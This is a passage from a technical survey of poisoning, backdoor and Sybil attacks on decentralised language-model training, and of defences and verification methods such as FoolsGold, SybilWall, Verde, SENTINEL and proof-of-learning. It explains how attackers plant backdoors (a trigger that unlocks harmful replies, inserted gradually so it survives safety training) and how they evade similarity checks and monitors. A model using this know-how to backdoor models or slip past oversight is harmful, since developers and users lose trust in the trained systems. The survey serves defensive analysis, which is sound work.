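Robust rules can harm training even without an attacker. Suppose an odd number of contributors each send either +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true average is zero, but the median and Krum must return +1 or −1. Karimireddy and colleagues show the same effect with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They made each digit half as common as the one before, so the two most common made up about 75% of the data. They then divided the images among 16 machines. Models trained with median-type rules reached only 75% accuracy because they learned only those two digits. Models trained with CenteredClip or the trimmed mean were not limited to 75%.

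This matters for language models because text contains many rare things. If only two of 20 contributors receive Welsh text, a rule that takes the middle value may discard most of what they learned about Welsh. Karimireddy and colleagues warn against using the median or Krum on such data, and mention language tasks.

Compression makes the coordinate-wise median harder to use. Each contributor to Covenant-72B sent only 64 of every 4,096 numbers, so the median of an entry would be zero unless more than half of the contributors happened to send it. Applied directly to such files, the median would discard most of the update even if everyone were honest.

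Differences in data also weaken the defence based on history. The contributor with Welsh text pushes the model in an unusual direction every round, as a patient attacker does, so averaging over time makes both more conspicuous. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that no method can reach an arbitrarily accurate solution when contributors' data differ in this way. The paper's own protocol, BTARD, which uses CenteredClip, therefore has every contributor draw from the same full dataset. An open network can do the same by assigning random portions of one dataset, but Templar-1B let contributors add text they chose themselves.

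An attacker doesn't need a large share of the accounts if the data are very unevenly divided. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) tested plain averaging with ten honest participants, each holding examples of a different digit, so that only one had any 1s. It then added fake participants whose 1s were labelled as 7s. One fake made the model read 35.9% of 1s as 7s. Two fakes, a sixth of the network, outnumbered the one honest participant with 1s and raised that to 96.2%, while accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%.

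### Looking for accounts that behave alike

Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold, the similarity check from the hospital experiment, to work without an honest majority. They reasoned that fakes under one operator share a goal and so give themselves away. A central server sets each account's weight in four steps:

1. It adds up each account's past updates and compares the totals by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two totals that point the same way and 0 for two that are unrelated.
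2. It finds each account's highest similarity to any other and subtracts it from 1. A correction beforehand protects honest accounts that happen to resemble a fake.
3. It divides all the results by the largest, so that at least one account has a value of 1.
4. It converts each value a into a weight, ln(a/(1 − a)) + 0.5, and cuts the weight off at 0 and 1. This drives most accounts towards no weight or full weight.

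Suppose the fakes have a similarity of 0.95 to one another and the honest accounts have a similarity of 0.2. The second step gives 0.05 for the fakes and 0.8 for the honest accounts, and the third gives about 0.06 and 1. After the last step, the fakes have no weight and the honest accounts have full weight. Adding more fakes doesn't help the attacker as long as their updates stay this similar.

Fung and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 990 fakes against ten honest participants. FoolsGold prevented the attack and kept accuracy high. They also tested Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several of the best-scoring updates. It failed once fakes exceeded about a third of the participants, even though they had given it the number of fakes.

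FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, whose updates don't resemble anyone else's. In one such test, on records of network intrusions, it also penalised an honest participant. Fung and colleagues suggest combining FoolsGold with Multi-Krum set to expect one bad account. In a test on MNIST, the combination stopped a lone attacker and a group of five fake accounts at the same time.

An attacker who knows that FoolsGold looks for similar updates can disguise the fakes. One fake adds random noise to its update and another subtracts the same noise, so the two look different but their sum is unchanged. This defeated FoolsGold when it compared all the parameters. Comparing only the 10% that mattered most to the model's output restored the defence, because noise in those parameters would interfere with the attack. When FoolsGold compared only 1%, honest participants began to look like colluders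 and accuracy suffered. For deep networks, Fung and colleagues compared only the final layer, so updates to the other layers went unchecked.

Fake contributors can also monitor how similar their updates are to one another and send harmful ones only while the similarity is low. When the similarity threshold was very strict, the attacker needed at least ten fakes for every honest participant whose data opposed the attack. Fung and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough accounts can succeed this way.

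The evidence is mixed on whether FoolsGold works when honest contributors all use one dataset, as they usually do in language-model training. Baruch and colleagues argue that it relies heavily on differences between participants' data. Fung and colleagues varied how much of their data the participants shared, up to a complete mixture, and the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time, because random selection of training examples kept the honest updates different enough. But the five fakes in that test all trained on the same mislabelled images and did not try to disguise themselves. In the hospital experiment, where the fakes added their own noise, FoolsGold ended up giving all the weight to the fakes.

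The formula can penalise honest accounts instead of fakes. If honest accounts have a similarity of 0.9 and disguised fakes only 0.3, the second step gives the honest accounts 0.1 and the fakes 0.7. Dividing by 0.7 gives 0.14 and 1, and the last step then gives the honest accounts no weight. Contributors to Covenant-72B may be at particular risk of this reversal because each update summed up 30 steps on a large amount of text, which averages out much of the randomness that separates honest accounts. Whether it would happen depends on how similar their updates actually were.

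### Comparing accounts without a central server

FoolsGold needs a server that sees every update. In a network without one, each participant averages its model with those of a few neighbours. An attacker can then place fake participants far apart, so that no honest participant has two of them as neighbours and can compare their updates.

*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) proposes a defence called SybilWall. Each participant keeps a signed running total of the models it has produced and sends it to its neighbours every round. It also forwards one total received from another participant, chosen at random but with a preference for those nearby. Participants can therefore compare a neighbour's total with those of more distant accounts and notice when two match. They use the distant totals only for this comparison. Each participant averages only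 its neighbours' models with its own, which always gets full weight.

The SybilWall experiments used 99 honest participants, each limited to eight connections. When honest participants had an average of four connections to fakes, most of the other rules failed, while SybilWall and FoolsGold were largely unaffected. When the average was one, SybilWall was still among the best. It was the only method that did consistently well across these tests, though another rule often matched or beat it in an individual test.

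SybilWall slowed backdoor attacks without stopping them. Their success rate kept rising over a long run. Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest ending training once accuracy levels off, before the model learns the backdoor, but that would be awkward for a language model with a fixed training plan of a trillion tokens. Attacks also worked better with fewer fake accounts, so SybilWall removes the advantage of having many accounts but does little to hinder a lone attacker. Adding a median step made the attacks less successful but also reduced accuracy somewhat.

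SybilWall also assumes that the attacker lacks the computing power to train a separate model for each fake, and will therefore send nearly the same model from all of them. AI training networks try to recruit operators with a lot of computing power, and Werthenbach and Pouwelse acknowledge that an operator with enough of it would break this assumption.

Message size would be a further obstacle at scale, because each message contains two running totals, each as large as the whole model. For a model with 72 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, that comes to 288 gigabytes per neighbour in every round.

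## Can a small minority plant a hidden behaviour?

A backdoor is harder to detect than an attack that makes a model worse at everything, because ordinary text rarely contains the trigger and so the loss hardly changes. Suppose a validator tests the model on a million documents, one of which contains the trigger. If the backdoor raises the loss on that document from 2 to 12, the average rises by 0.00001, which nobody would notice. Honest training in the same update would easily outweigh that increase, so a rule that rewards falling loss, such as the Gauntlet score on Templar-1B, can end up paying the attacker for an update that contains the backdoor.

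Researchers planted backdoors in jointly trained models well before anyone trained large language models over the internet. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reviews several early cases. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model that predicts the next word, and it worked more than 90% of the time. Bhagoji and colleagues needed only one malicious participant to make a model misclassify a chosen input every time. Both attacked systems that simply average participants' updates, but Baruch and colleagues planted backdoors that also got past rules designed to resist malicious updates.

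### How many poisoned documents does it take?

Earlier studies of language models assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. That would make large models fairly safe, because an attacker would have to supply a billion poisoned tokens to make up 0.1% of a trillion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned text or the number of poisoned documents.

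Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. Each run included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random, and they repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models. The backdoor caused the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase, a fairly harmless behaviour that is easy to measure during training.

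One hundred poisoned documents were too few to plant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 250, perplexity after the trigger rose by over 200, and a rise of 50 already makes the text noticeably worse. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

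In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied how often poisoned text appeared and how much of it went into each batch (the text used for one training step). The number of poisoned samples again mattered most, although the attack needed more of them when many shared a batch. The researchers suspect this is because the model has to train on poisoned text in a certain number of separate steps. Accuracy on eight standard benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point in the one backdoored Pythia model they checked.

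Fine-tuning, where developers train a finished model further on examples of the behaviour they want, gave similar results. To plant the German backdoor, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, the backdoor needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80% of the time.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor in Pythia, and simulated safety training almost eliminated it. The safety training countered the planted behaviour directly by teaching the model to answer German questions in English. Developers who don't know what an attacker planted can't target their training so well. Souly and colleagues cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who found that backdoors could survive standard safety training, particularly in larger models. Souly and colleagues' experiments don't show whether 250 documents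 would be enough for a more complicated behaviour, or for a model much larger than 13 billion parameters.

### From poisoned documents to poisoned updates

Souly and colleagues trained each model on a single pool of text, whereas an attacker in an open network sends in an update. In the simplest kind of decentralised training, this makes no difference. If 20 contributors each compute a gradient on 50 documents and the network averages the gradients after every step, the result is the same as one gradient on all 1,000 documents, and a poisoned document has a weight of one in 1,000 either way. Averaging with honest contributors therefore gives no more protection than an ordinary large batch, which didn't stop the backdoors in the experiments from working.

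The figure of 250 documents doesn't transfer directly to a run like Covenant-72B, where contributors exchanged compressed pseudo-gradients. The true number could be higher or lower. Compression may at first discard the small changes caused by a few poisoned documents, in which case they reach the shared model late and weakened. The number also depends on training settings. In one test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

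A participant who writes the update has two advantages over someone who can only slip documents into a dataset. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that the participant can send any numbers, while poisoned data can produce only updates that could come from training on some dataset. The participant can also keep sending poison until the last round, which leaves no clean training afterwards to weaken the backdoor.

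A contributor also has plenty of data in which to hide the poison. With the average number of contributors in Covenant-72B, one who held a place throughout training would have processed around 65 billion tokens, and the poison used in the experiments would have made up one part in 155,000 of them.

A contributor who replaces assigned text has broken the rules, and a network that checks the work might find out. But if the poison is already in the agreed dataset, honest contributors will train on it as instructed, and the model will have a backdoor even though the training was carried out as specified.

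### A backdoor from one stage of a split model

When a network splits the model into stages, a contributor directly controls part of the model. Lu and colleagues (2024) showed that a malicious contributor can ruin training by corrupting the numbers their stage passes on, but anyone watching the loss would notice. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) tested a less noticeable attack, which they believe is the first backdoor attack on this kind of training.

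The researchers split a Llama model with 1 billion parameters into four stages and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker held only the second stage and saw neither the users' text nor the model's replies. Before the joint training, the attacker prepared a version of that stage that made the model answer dangerous requests when a trigger word appeared, then gradually blended the change in during training.

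Validation loss (the loss on text kept out of training) hardly differed from that of a clean run. On harmful requests, the trigger cut the share of safe replies from 80% to 6%, as measured by a separate safety model. After an extra round of safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests. When the attacker made the whole change at the start, the same safety training erased it, so inserting the backdoor gradually made it more durable as well as harder to see.

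Three of the four participants were honest, but their majority did not help because none of them held a copy of the attacked stage. Pluralis-8B had several machines on each stage and regularly averaged part of their parameters, which would have diluted one machine's changes. Ersoy and colleagues did not test such an arrangement or any defence. Their attacker also knew the starting model and exactly how the network had divided it. The starting model is hard to keep secret in an open run, and an attacker unsure of the division could prepare for each possible stage with extra work.

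*SENTINEL* (2026) proposes using running averages to check what the stages send one another. The main experiments trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 machines, arranged in 16 stages of eight, with two malicious machines in each stage. The checks identified the malicious machines with high accuracy across several attacks. It is less clear whether they would catch a backdoor that builds up slowly, since a stage that changes a little at a time may never depart far from its own recent average. The tests also used final validation loss as a measure of harm, and that would not have revealed the backdoor in the Llama model.

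### Rewarding the right answer with the wrong contents

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and training makes the better ones more likely. Contributors can share the work by exchanging written answers, which are far smaller than gradients. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, attacked this kind of training with correct answers that contained extra material.

They used a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares several answers to the same question. An automatic checker typically gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result and format are right and 0 otherwise. The answer's advantage is

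(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Suppose only three of the 12 answers in a group are correct, and all three come from an attacker. Each of those gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.7, and training makes every word in them more likely, including an irrelevant sentence that the attacker added and the checker ignored. If six of the nine honest answers are also correct, the advantage falls to about 0.6, and the correct honest answers, which don't contain the sentence, get the same boost. Attacks are therefore most powerful while the honest models are still poor at the task.

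The main experiments had three honest models and one malicious participant, who supplied 25% of the answers. The models had 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 100 rounds on mathematics or programming questions. Blagoev and colleagues tried four attacks and two defences. One defence rejected any answer containing a token that was not among the current model's 50 most likely choices. The other asked a separate model with 14 billion parameters to judge each answer.

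| Planted behaviour | Result in the honest models | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase in the reasoning | Almost 100% success within 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Treating 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 as 5 | About 90% success | Failed | Behaviour spread until round 50, then faded |
| Importing a code library that the attacker could own | More than 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
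| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Failed | Failed |

None of these behaviours needs a secret trigger, so they are targeted poisoning rather than backdoors in the strict sense. A person reading the answers would probably spot the irrelevant phrase. But the reward measures only whether the answer is right, so, like validation loss, it does not show what else the model has learned. The code library is the most worrying of the four, because its owner could add malicious code after developers release the model.

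When all participants answered the same questions, the attack failed if the attacker's share of the network was very small, because honest answers outnumbered poisoned ones in every group. But when participants chose their own questions and supplied all the answers to them, reducing the attacker's share hardly reduced the attack's success, because the attacker still supplied every answer in the groups it submitted.

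In a separate test, the judge let through under 4% of the poisoned mathematics answers, but it also rejected about a quarter of the correct, honest ones. A larger judge with 32 billion parameters accepted nearly all the honest answers, but also 37% of those with the irrelevant phrase. The attackers did not try to fool either defence, and Blagoev and colleagues expect that a judge could be vulnerable to text written to manipulate it.

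### Do real attackers control enough machines?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that research on poisoning exaggerates the danger because it assumes attackers control too many machines. Google's Gboard keyboard, which learns from its users' phones, has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would need 250 million phones. An attacker who wants to write the updates that phones send has to buy and modify phones at about $25 each, or break into other people's and stay undetected. They estimate that such attackers could realistically control at most 0.01% of participants, and that those who only corrupt the data on a device could control at most 0.1%.

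At these shares, attacks reduced accuracy by no more than one percentage point when the server used any of three defences, including a simple limit on the size of each update. Plain averaging also mostly withstood the attacks, though the paper's figures vary. For a task with 34,000 simulated participants, 0.01% of them writing malicious updates, the introduction reports a loss of ten points and the results section reports about two.

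Much of this safety comes from random selection. If three of 34,000 phones are malicious and the server picks 50 a round, a malicious phone takes part in about one round in 230. Runs with a few dozen contributors don't have this protection. One place in a full Covenant-72B round is 5% of the total, which is 500 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for an attacker who writes updates. The same contributor can also return in almost every round. Pluralis-8B admitted roughly 60 contributors at a time, so one contributor would be 1.7% of the total.

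Shejwalkar and colleagues' paper does consider groups of up to 100 participants, such as banks, hospitals and other large organisations. It rules out malicious updates from them because they have contracts to honour and professionally maintained software. Contributors to an open run have no such contract, and they own the machines, so they can send malicious updates without breaking into anything. The paper also assumes that the operator has already dealt with Sybil attacks.

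Some of their evidence does apply to small networks. In a simulation with 50 organisations, mislabelled data had no effect on overall accuracy under plain averaging, even when a few of the organisations held all of it. A contributor who merely trains on bad data would probably do little general damage to an open run either. The price of a cheap phone is also a poor guide to the cost of joining a run like Covenant-72B.

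But the experiments measured only general damage. As Shejwalkar and colleagues note in an appendix, ruining a model's answers to nearly every input is much harder than changing its answers to a few. Simple mislabelling, which did not affect overall accuracy, can plant a backdoor even when the server uses state-of-the-art defences. Their results therefore don't conflict with those of Souly and colleagues.

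### What a limit on an attacker's share can prevent

Keeping attackers below half of the accounts, or below a stricter limit, restricts how far they can push the average in each round. This limits general damage, and in some forms of reinforcement learning a low enough share of attackers also stops targeted poisoning. But the same limit may not prevent backdoors.

An attacker with a share s of a run on T tokens processes about s × T of them. If a backdoor takes K poisoned tokens regardless of the run's length, the attacker falls short only if s < K/T. With K at 420,000, the limit is about 1 in 620,000 for the 13-billion-parameter model and about 1 in 2.6 million for a run as long as Covenant-72B's. The permitted share shrinks as the run grows, and a network with 20 places can't enforce either limit because its smallest possible share is 1 in 20.

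K is uncertain, especially for compressed pseudo-gradients. But even if a backdoor in such a run took 1,000 times as much poison as in the experiments, one contributor's 65 billion tokens would be about 150 times the amount needed. To prevent backdoors, a network would need to limit how much text a contributor can replace undetected over the whole run.

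## Can a network verify that the training work was done?

The most direct way to check whether a contributor trained on its assigned text is to repeat the work and compare the results. Repeating all of it would at least double the computation needed for training. Checks that need less computation either cover only part of the work or establish something weaker than correctness.

### Repeating a random sample

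An audit recomputes a randomly chosen piece of a contributor's work. If a contributor fakes a share f of its tasks and the network audits a share q of all tasks at random, the chance that any one task is both faked and audited is fq. Over n independent tasks, the chance of catching the contributor at least once is

1 − (1 − fq)^n

Suppose a free-rider fakes one task in ten and the network audits one in twenty. The chance of exposure is then 0.5% per task, 39% over 100 tasks and 99.3% over 1,000. The audits add 5% to the training computation, so a run with 20 contributors would need about one extra machine of the same kind. They also expose copying, because a file copied from another contributor doesn't match the copier's own text. Contributors must hand in their results before they learn which ones the network will audit, or they will fake only the others.

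Audits work well against free-riders, who have to fake many tasks to save much electricity, but a poisoner may need to fake only a few. At the same audit rate, a contributor who fakes five tasks out of 1,000 has a 22% chance of being caught, and one who fakes a single task has a 5% chance. A single round could be enough for the poisoner. Even if a full-time Covenant-72B contributor's 65 billion tokens are spread over 10,000 rounds, each round has 6.5 million, far more than the 420,000 poisoned tokens that Souly and colleagues needed. A careful attacker would probably still use several rounds, because putting all the poison in one can make it less effective.

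If a network audits 5% of tasks at random, a cheat gets away with 19 faked tasks on average before being caught. If new accounts are free, the cheat can then open another and start again, so audits deter cheating only if failing one is expensive, for example because it brings a fine.

An audit may also finish after the update has entered the shared model, since recomputing a 20-minute round takes about 20 minutes on similar hardware. *SENTINEL* rejects random checks for split models because some attacks ruin training within a few steps. A network can wait for the audit before averaging updates, which slows every round, or return to an earlier copy of the model if an update fails its audit.

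The auditor also needs every input to the result. The shared model and the assigned text aren't enough to reproduce a Covenant-72B file, because the file also depends on a remainder, as large as the model, that the contributor carried over from earlier rounds. A contributor could invent a remainder to explain a false update, so an auditable network would have to make contributors record a fingerprint of their remainder every round.

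### Why two honest machines disagree

Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it instead adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

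A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processors and combines the partial results. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains that the split depends on the number of processors and the amount of memory, so different GPU models add the same numbers in different orders. Even on a single GPU, the order can change with how the data are laid out in memory.

An auditor therefore has to accept results that are close to its own. On Psyche, compression adds to the differences, because each machine's selection of numbers depends on its slightly different copy of the model. Nous Research proposes comparing two updates with several measures at once. One counts how many of the selected entries appear in both updates, but an attacker could pass this check by shuffling them. Another compares the updates position by position, and a third measures the total size of the differences.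 The normal range for each measure has to come from tests on honest machines.

An attacker can exploit whatever range the auditor allows. Suppose honest machines differ by up to 0.0001 on a parameter and the auditor accepts that much. Honest rounding errors go in both directions and largely cancel out, but an attacker can add 0.0001 in the same direction every round. If the attacker holds one of 20 places, that moves the shared parameter by 0.025 over 5,000 rounds, unless training on other text pulls it back. Nous Research acknowledges that nobody yet knows how far such an attacker could steer a run and that finding out will take experiments.

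### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Verde, a system from the company Gensyn, removes the tolerance by making honest machines produce identical results. A client gives the same job to two or more providers. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power works out who is wrong. In a dispute between two providers over a job of 8,000 training steps, Verde would work like this:

1. During training, both providers save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the optimiser's internal state, every 400 steps. They send the referee a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if any number changes.
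2. The referee finds the first checkpoint where the hashes differ. The providers agreed 400 steps earlier, so the error lies in between.
3. Both providers repeat those 400 steps and send hashes every 20 steps. They then repeat the first disputed block of 20 and send a hash for every step, which identifies the first step on which they disagree.
4. They divide that step into its operations, such as matrix multiplications, and send hashes of what went into and came out of each one. The referee finds the first operation that differs.
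5. If the providers list different operations, the referee consults the client's specification. If they list different inputs, it checks them against hashes on which both had agreed. It recomputes the operation only if the inputs match and the outputs don't.

With 20 checkpoints at each level, each provider repeats less than 6% of the job. Arun and colleagues estimate that checking one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

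Verde can compare hashes only if honest providers' results match to the last bit, since a single rounding difference would look like fraud. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library that fixes the order of additions wherever the order affects the result. In a matrix multiplication, RepOps can still compute different entries in parallel, but it always adds the terms of each entry in the same order.

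This slows training. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 67% longer to train on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the older T4. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model took 126% longer. The library supported only 32-bit numbers, whereas large runs normally use 16 bits or fewer to save time and memory, so the slowdown compared with a normal large run would be greater. It also guaranteed matching results only when each provider used a single GPU, and contributors to Covenant-72B needed eight each.

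Srivastava and colleagues (2024) also reduce rounding differences, but by having the provider calculate with extra precision and then round the result. The provider records the borderline cases so that an auditor can round them the same way. This made training GPT-2 only 1.2 to 1.4 times slower. Arun and colleagues object that the method relies on every hardware difference staying within the extra digits, which is not guaranteed. The record also took up 18 megabytes per training step.

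### When every provider is the same operator

Verde guarantees a correct result if at least one provider is honest. It doesn't need an honest majority because the referee settles each dispute by checking the computation rather than by taking a vote.

The guarantee fails if one operator owns all the hired accounts. The operator can send the same false result from each account, so no dispute begins and the client accepts it. If the accounts send different false results, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the last. If the operator runs 100 fake accounts in a network of 200, two providers picked at random will both be fake about one time in four. With five providers, the chance that all are fake falls to 3%, but the client pays for the job five times.

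The attacker doesn't need to do the work twice, because they can instantly copy the first account's result to the second. Verde therefore still needs a limit on how many accounts an operator can hold. Even with a limit, separate owners can collude. Arun and colleagues say that providers need to be unlikely to collude or to share a data centre whose failure would affect them all. They leave open how to pay providers for the original work and for taking part in disputes.

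According to Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production*, the company assigns two providers to each task and has deployed Verde in Judge, a product for checking evaluations of models. Training a model takes much longer than evaluating one, so a network could instead duplicate just a random sample of training tasks and use Verde to settle any disagreement. That would cost less, but under the audit formula, the chance of catching an attacker who cheats rarely would again be limited.

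### A training log as evidence

A contributor could instead keep a record of its work, which a single verifier can check later. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed this in *Proof-of-Learning* for settling who owns a model and for checking untrusted machines in joint training. The contributor saves the model's parameters at regular intervals, along with the training settings and a list of the examples used. The verifier starts from one saved copy, repeats the training up to the next, and accepts that interval if its result is within a distance δ of the saved one. This tolerance has to be larger than the rounding differences but much smaller than the distance between two separate training runs.

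Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log for a finished model takes at least as much computation as training it. A forger who knows the final parameters could try to work backwards, but reversing a step of gradient descent is at least as much work as taking it. To save effort, the verifier could check only the largest updates, on the assumption that false logs contain sudden jumps.

Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, found a way to forge logs without working backwards. The forger draws a straight line from some starting parameters to the stolen model and saves copies along it, each less than the tolerance, δ, from the last. The forger then alters the training examples until they produce almost no change in the model. When the verifier repeats a step, the model barely moves, so the next logged copy is close enough to pass. If the line is 10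 long and δ is 0.1, a little over 100 copies are enough.

In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) could not reproduce this attack under strict settings. It worked when saved copies were 100 training steps apart and the tolerance was 10% of the distance between separate runs. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, it failed when they cut both numbers to a tenth of those values. Since the verifier chooses these numbers, the attack would be easy to prevent.

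Fang and colleagues found other attacks that worked across different settings and needed a fraction of the resources the earlier attack did. These attacks exploit the verifier's tolerance for rounding errors and its practice of checking only the largest updates. A forger who knows this rule can control which updates are checked, for example by including a few large, honest ones and making all the false ones smaller. Choosing updates at random prevents this. The tolerance is harder to fix, because nobody has a precise model of how rounding errors grow during training. Fang and colleagues conclude that a provably secure version would require a better theory of how deep learning works.

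Even a log that passes the check doesn't establish exactly what happened in training. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that many different sets of parameters can lie within the tolerance, so a successful check shows only that the next checkpoint is plausible. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes a way to replace training examples in a log with others that produce almost the same updates, so a log can pass even though it lists the wrong data.

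An open network is in a better position than the judge of an ownership dispute because it can assign the text and settings in advance, which stops a forger from altering examples to suit the log. It can also demand each file before announcing which steps it will check. The method then becomes an ordinary random audit with saved intermediate results, and its remaining weakness is the tolerance.

### Checking text from untrusted machines

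In reinforcement learning, contributors can generate answers while a trusted machine does the training, and answers are easier to check than updates. A language model writes one token at a time because each token depends on those before it, but a verifier can process the finished text in parallel.

*TOPLOC* (2025) uses this difference. While a contributor's machine generates an answer, it produces a small fingerprint of the model's intermediate calculations, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Storing the calculations themselves would take over 1,000 times as much space. The verifier runs the finished text through the model and checks its own calculations against the fingerprint, allowing for differences between GPUs. In tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

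Prime Intellect used this check for a model that learned from answers generated on strangers' machines. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that the verifier can work up to 100 times faster than the machine that generated the answer. The verifier can save more time by checking only a random sample. Contributors receive rewards for valid batches and penalties for invalid ones, and they don't know which batches the verifier will check.

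The fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but a contributor could write the answer by hand, run the model over it and submit a valid fingerprint. INTELLECT-2 therefore also checks whether the tokens look as if the model had chosen them, and whether the data are sensible. However, a check on token choice failed to stop the false arithmetic in Blagoev and colleagues' experiments.

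### Watching the traffic between stages

In a split model, checks on the messages between stages have to keep up with training. SENTINEL places trusted verifier machines between the stages. Each verifier keeps a momentum-style running average of the messages from all the machines at a stage and compares each new message with it, without repeating the work. The weight of the old average, β, is 0.9 for the numbers passed forward and 0.8 for the gradients passed back. The verifier compares messages in four ways, including the average size of the differences and the share of numbers with the wrong sign. It sets its limits from the spread of recent honest messages. SENTINEL expels a machine immediately if it exceeds a limit by a factor of 100. It also expels a machine after five smaller violations, but 100 clean steps in a row remove one from the count.

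In the main experiments without verifiers, an attacker that sent only zeros forward raised the final loss from 3.82 to 11.76. With verifiers, the network expelled such attackers after about six steps, and the final loss was 3.81. The verifiers also caught, every time, an attacker that knew the method and kept its own running average to drift slowly in a chosen direction.

The verifiers missed every machine that reversed the gradients or flipped the signs of some of their numbers, and the final loss rose to between 3.89 and 3.99. *SENTINEL* argues that undetected attacks do little harm. These did far less harm than the ones the verifiers caught, but a loss of 3.99 still means a perplexity about 19% higher than in the clean run, a noticeable loss of quality.

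The method relies on the strong assumptions that the verifiers and the machines with the first and last layers are honest, that every machine behaves honestly during the first 1,000 steps while the averages settle, and that fewer than half of the machines at each stage are malicious. When three of the eight machines at each stage were malicious, detection kept working as long as no more than 60% of the attackers acted together. Above that share, the verifiers increasingly accused honest machines.

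Random assignment helps to keep attackers from gathering at one stage. With p stages, d machines on each and b malicious machines in total, every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε if

b ≤ dp/2 − p√((d/2) × ln(p/ε))

For the 16 stages of eight machines in the experiments, the formula gives no guarantee at 95% confidence, even against a single attacker. But the formula is conservative, since with 13 of the 128 machines malicious, the chance that some stage loses its honest majority is about 6%. With 100 machines at each of 16 stages, the formula allows about a third of them to be malicious, though one operator might own that many in an open network.

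### Cryptographic proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets a contributor convince anyone that it carried out a specified calculation, without revealing private inputs or having another machine repeat the work. The verifier doesn't have to trust the contributor, the chip or any other participant. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how such proofs work for neural networks.

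The contributor turns the calculation into equations between whole numbers and commits to all the values by publishing a short fingerprint of them. The verifier then sends random challenges. If the equations don't hold, the contributor has only a negligible chance of answering consistently. Each entry in a matrix product is a long sum, and a technique called sumcheck lets the verifier check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds. The proof is quick to check but slow to produce, because the contributor still has to process every term.

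The proof must also account for every intermediate value and gradient. GPUs do AI arithmetic quickly in 8 or 16 bits, while many proof systems need whole numbers of about 256 bits. The systems that Xia and colleagues tested required converting the model to whole numbers or fixed-point numbers first. This removes rounding disputes, but the proof then covers a slightly different calculation from the one performed in a training run that uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

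The most advanced training proofs for language models cover low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters fixed. Xia and colleagues report that for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, VeriLoRA took 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step on an A100, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Committing to the values took another 156 to 554 seconds. At that ratio, proving one 20-minute round of Covenant-72B would take two weeks on the contributor's own hardware. It may take longer, because the round changes all the parameters and not just an add-on.

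*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is harder to prove than running a finished model because it is long and often random, and each step depends on the last. Kaizen, a 2024 system, combines the proofs of many steps into one. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Kaizen still needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network.

Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by proving how well the finished model performs rather than how it was trained. The trainer commits to the model before an auditor chooses the test text, so it can't tune the model to that text. The trainer then proves the model's loss on the text. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a 512-token text, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to verify, regardless of how long training had lasted. But a backdoored model would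 still pass unless the auditor's text contained the trigger.

### Letting the chip vouch for the work

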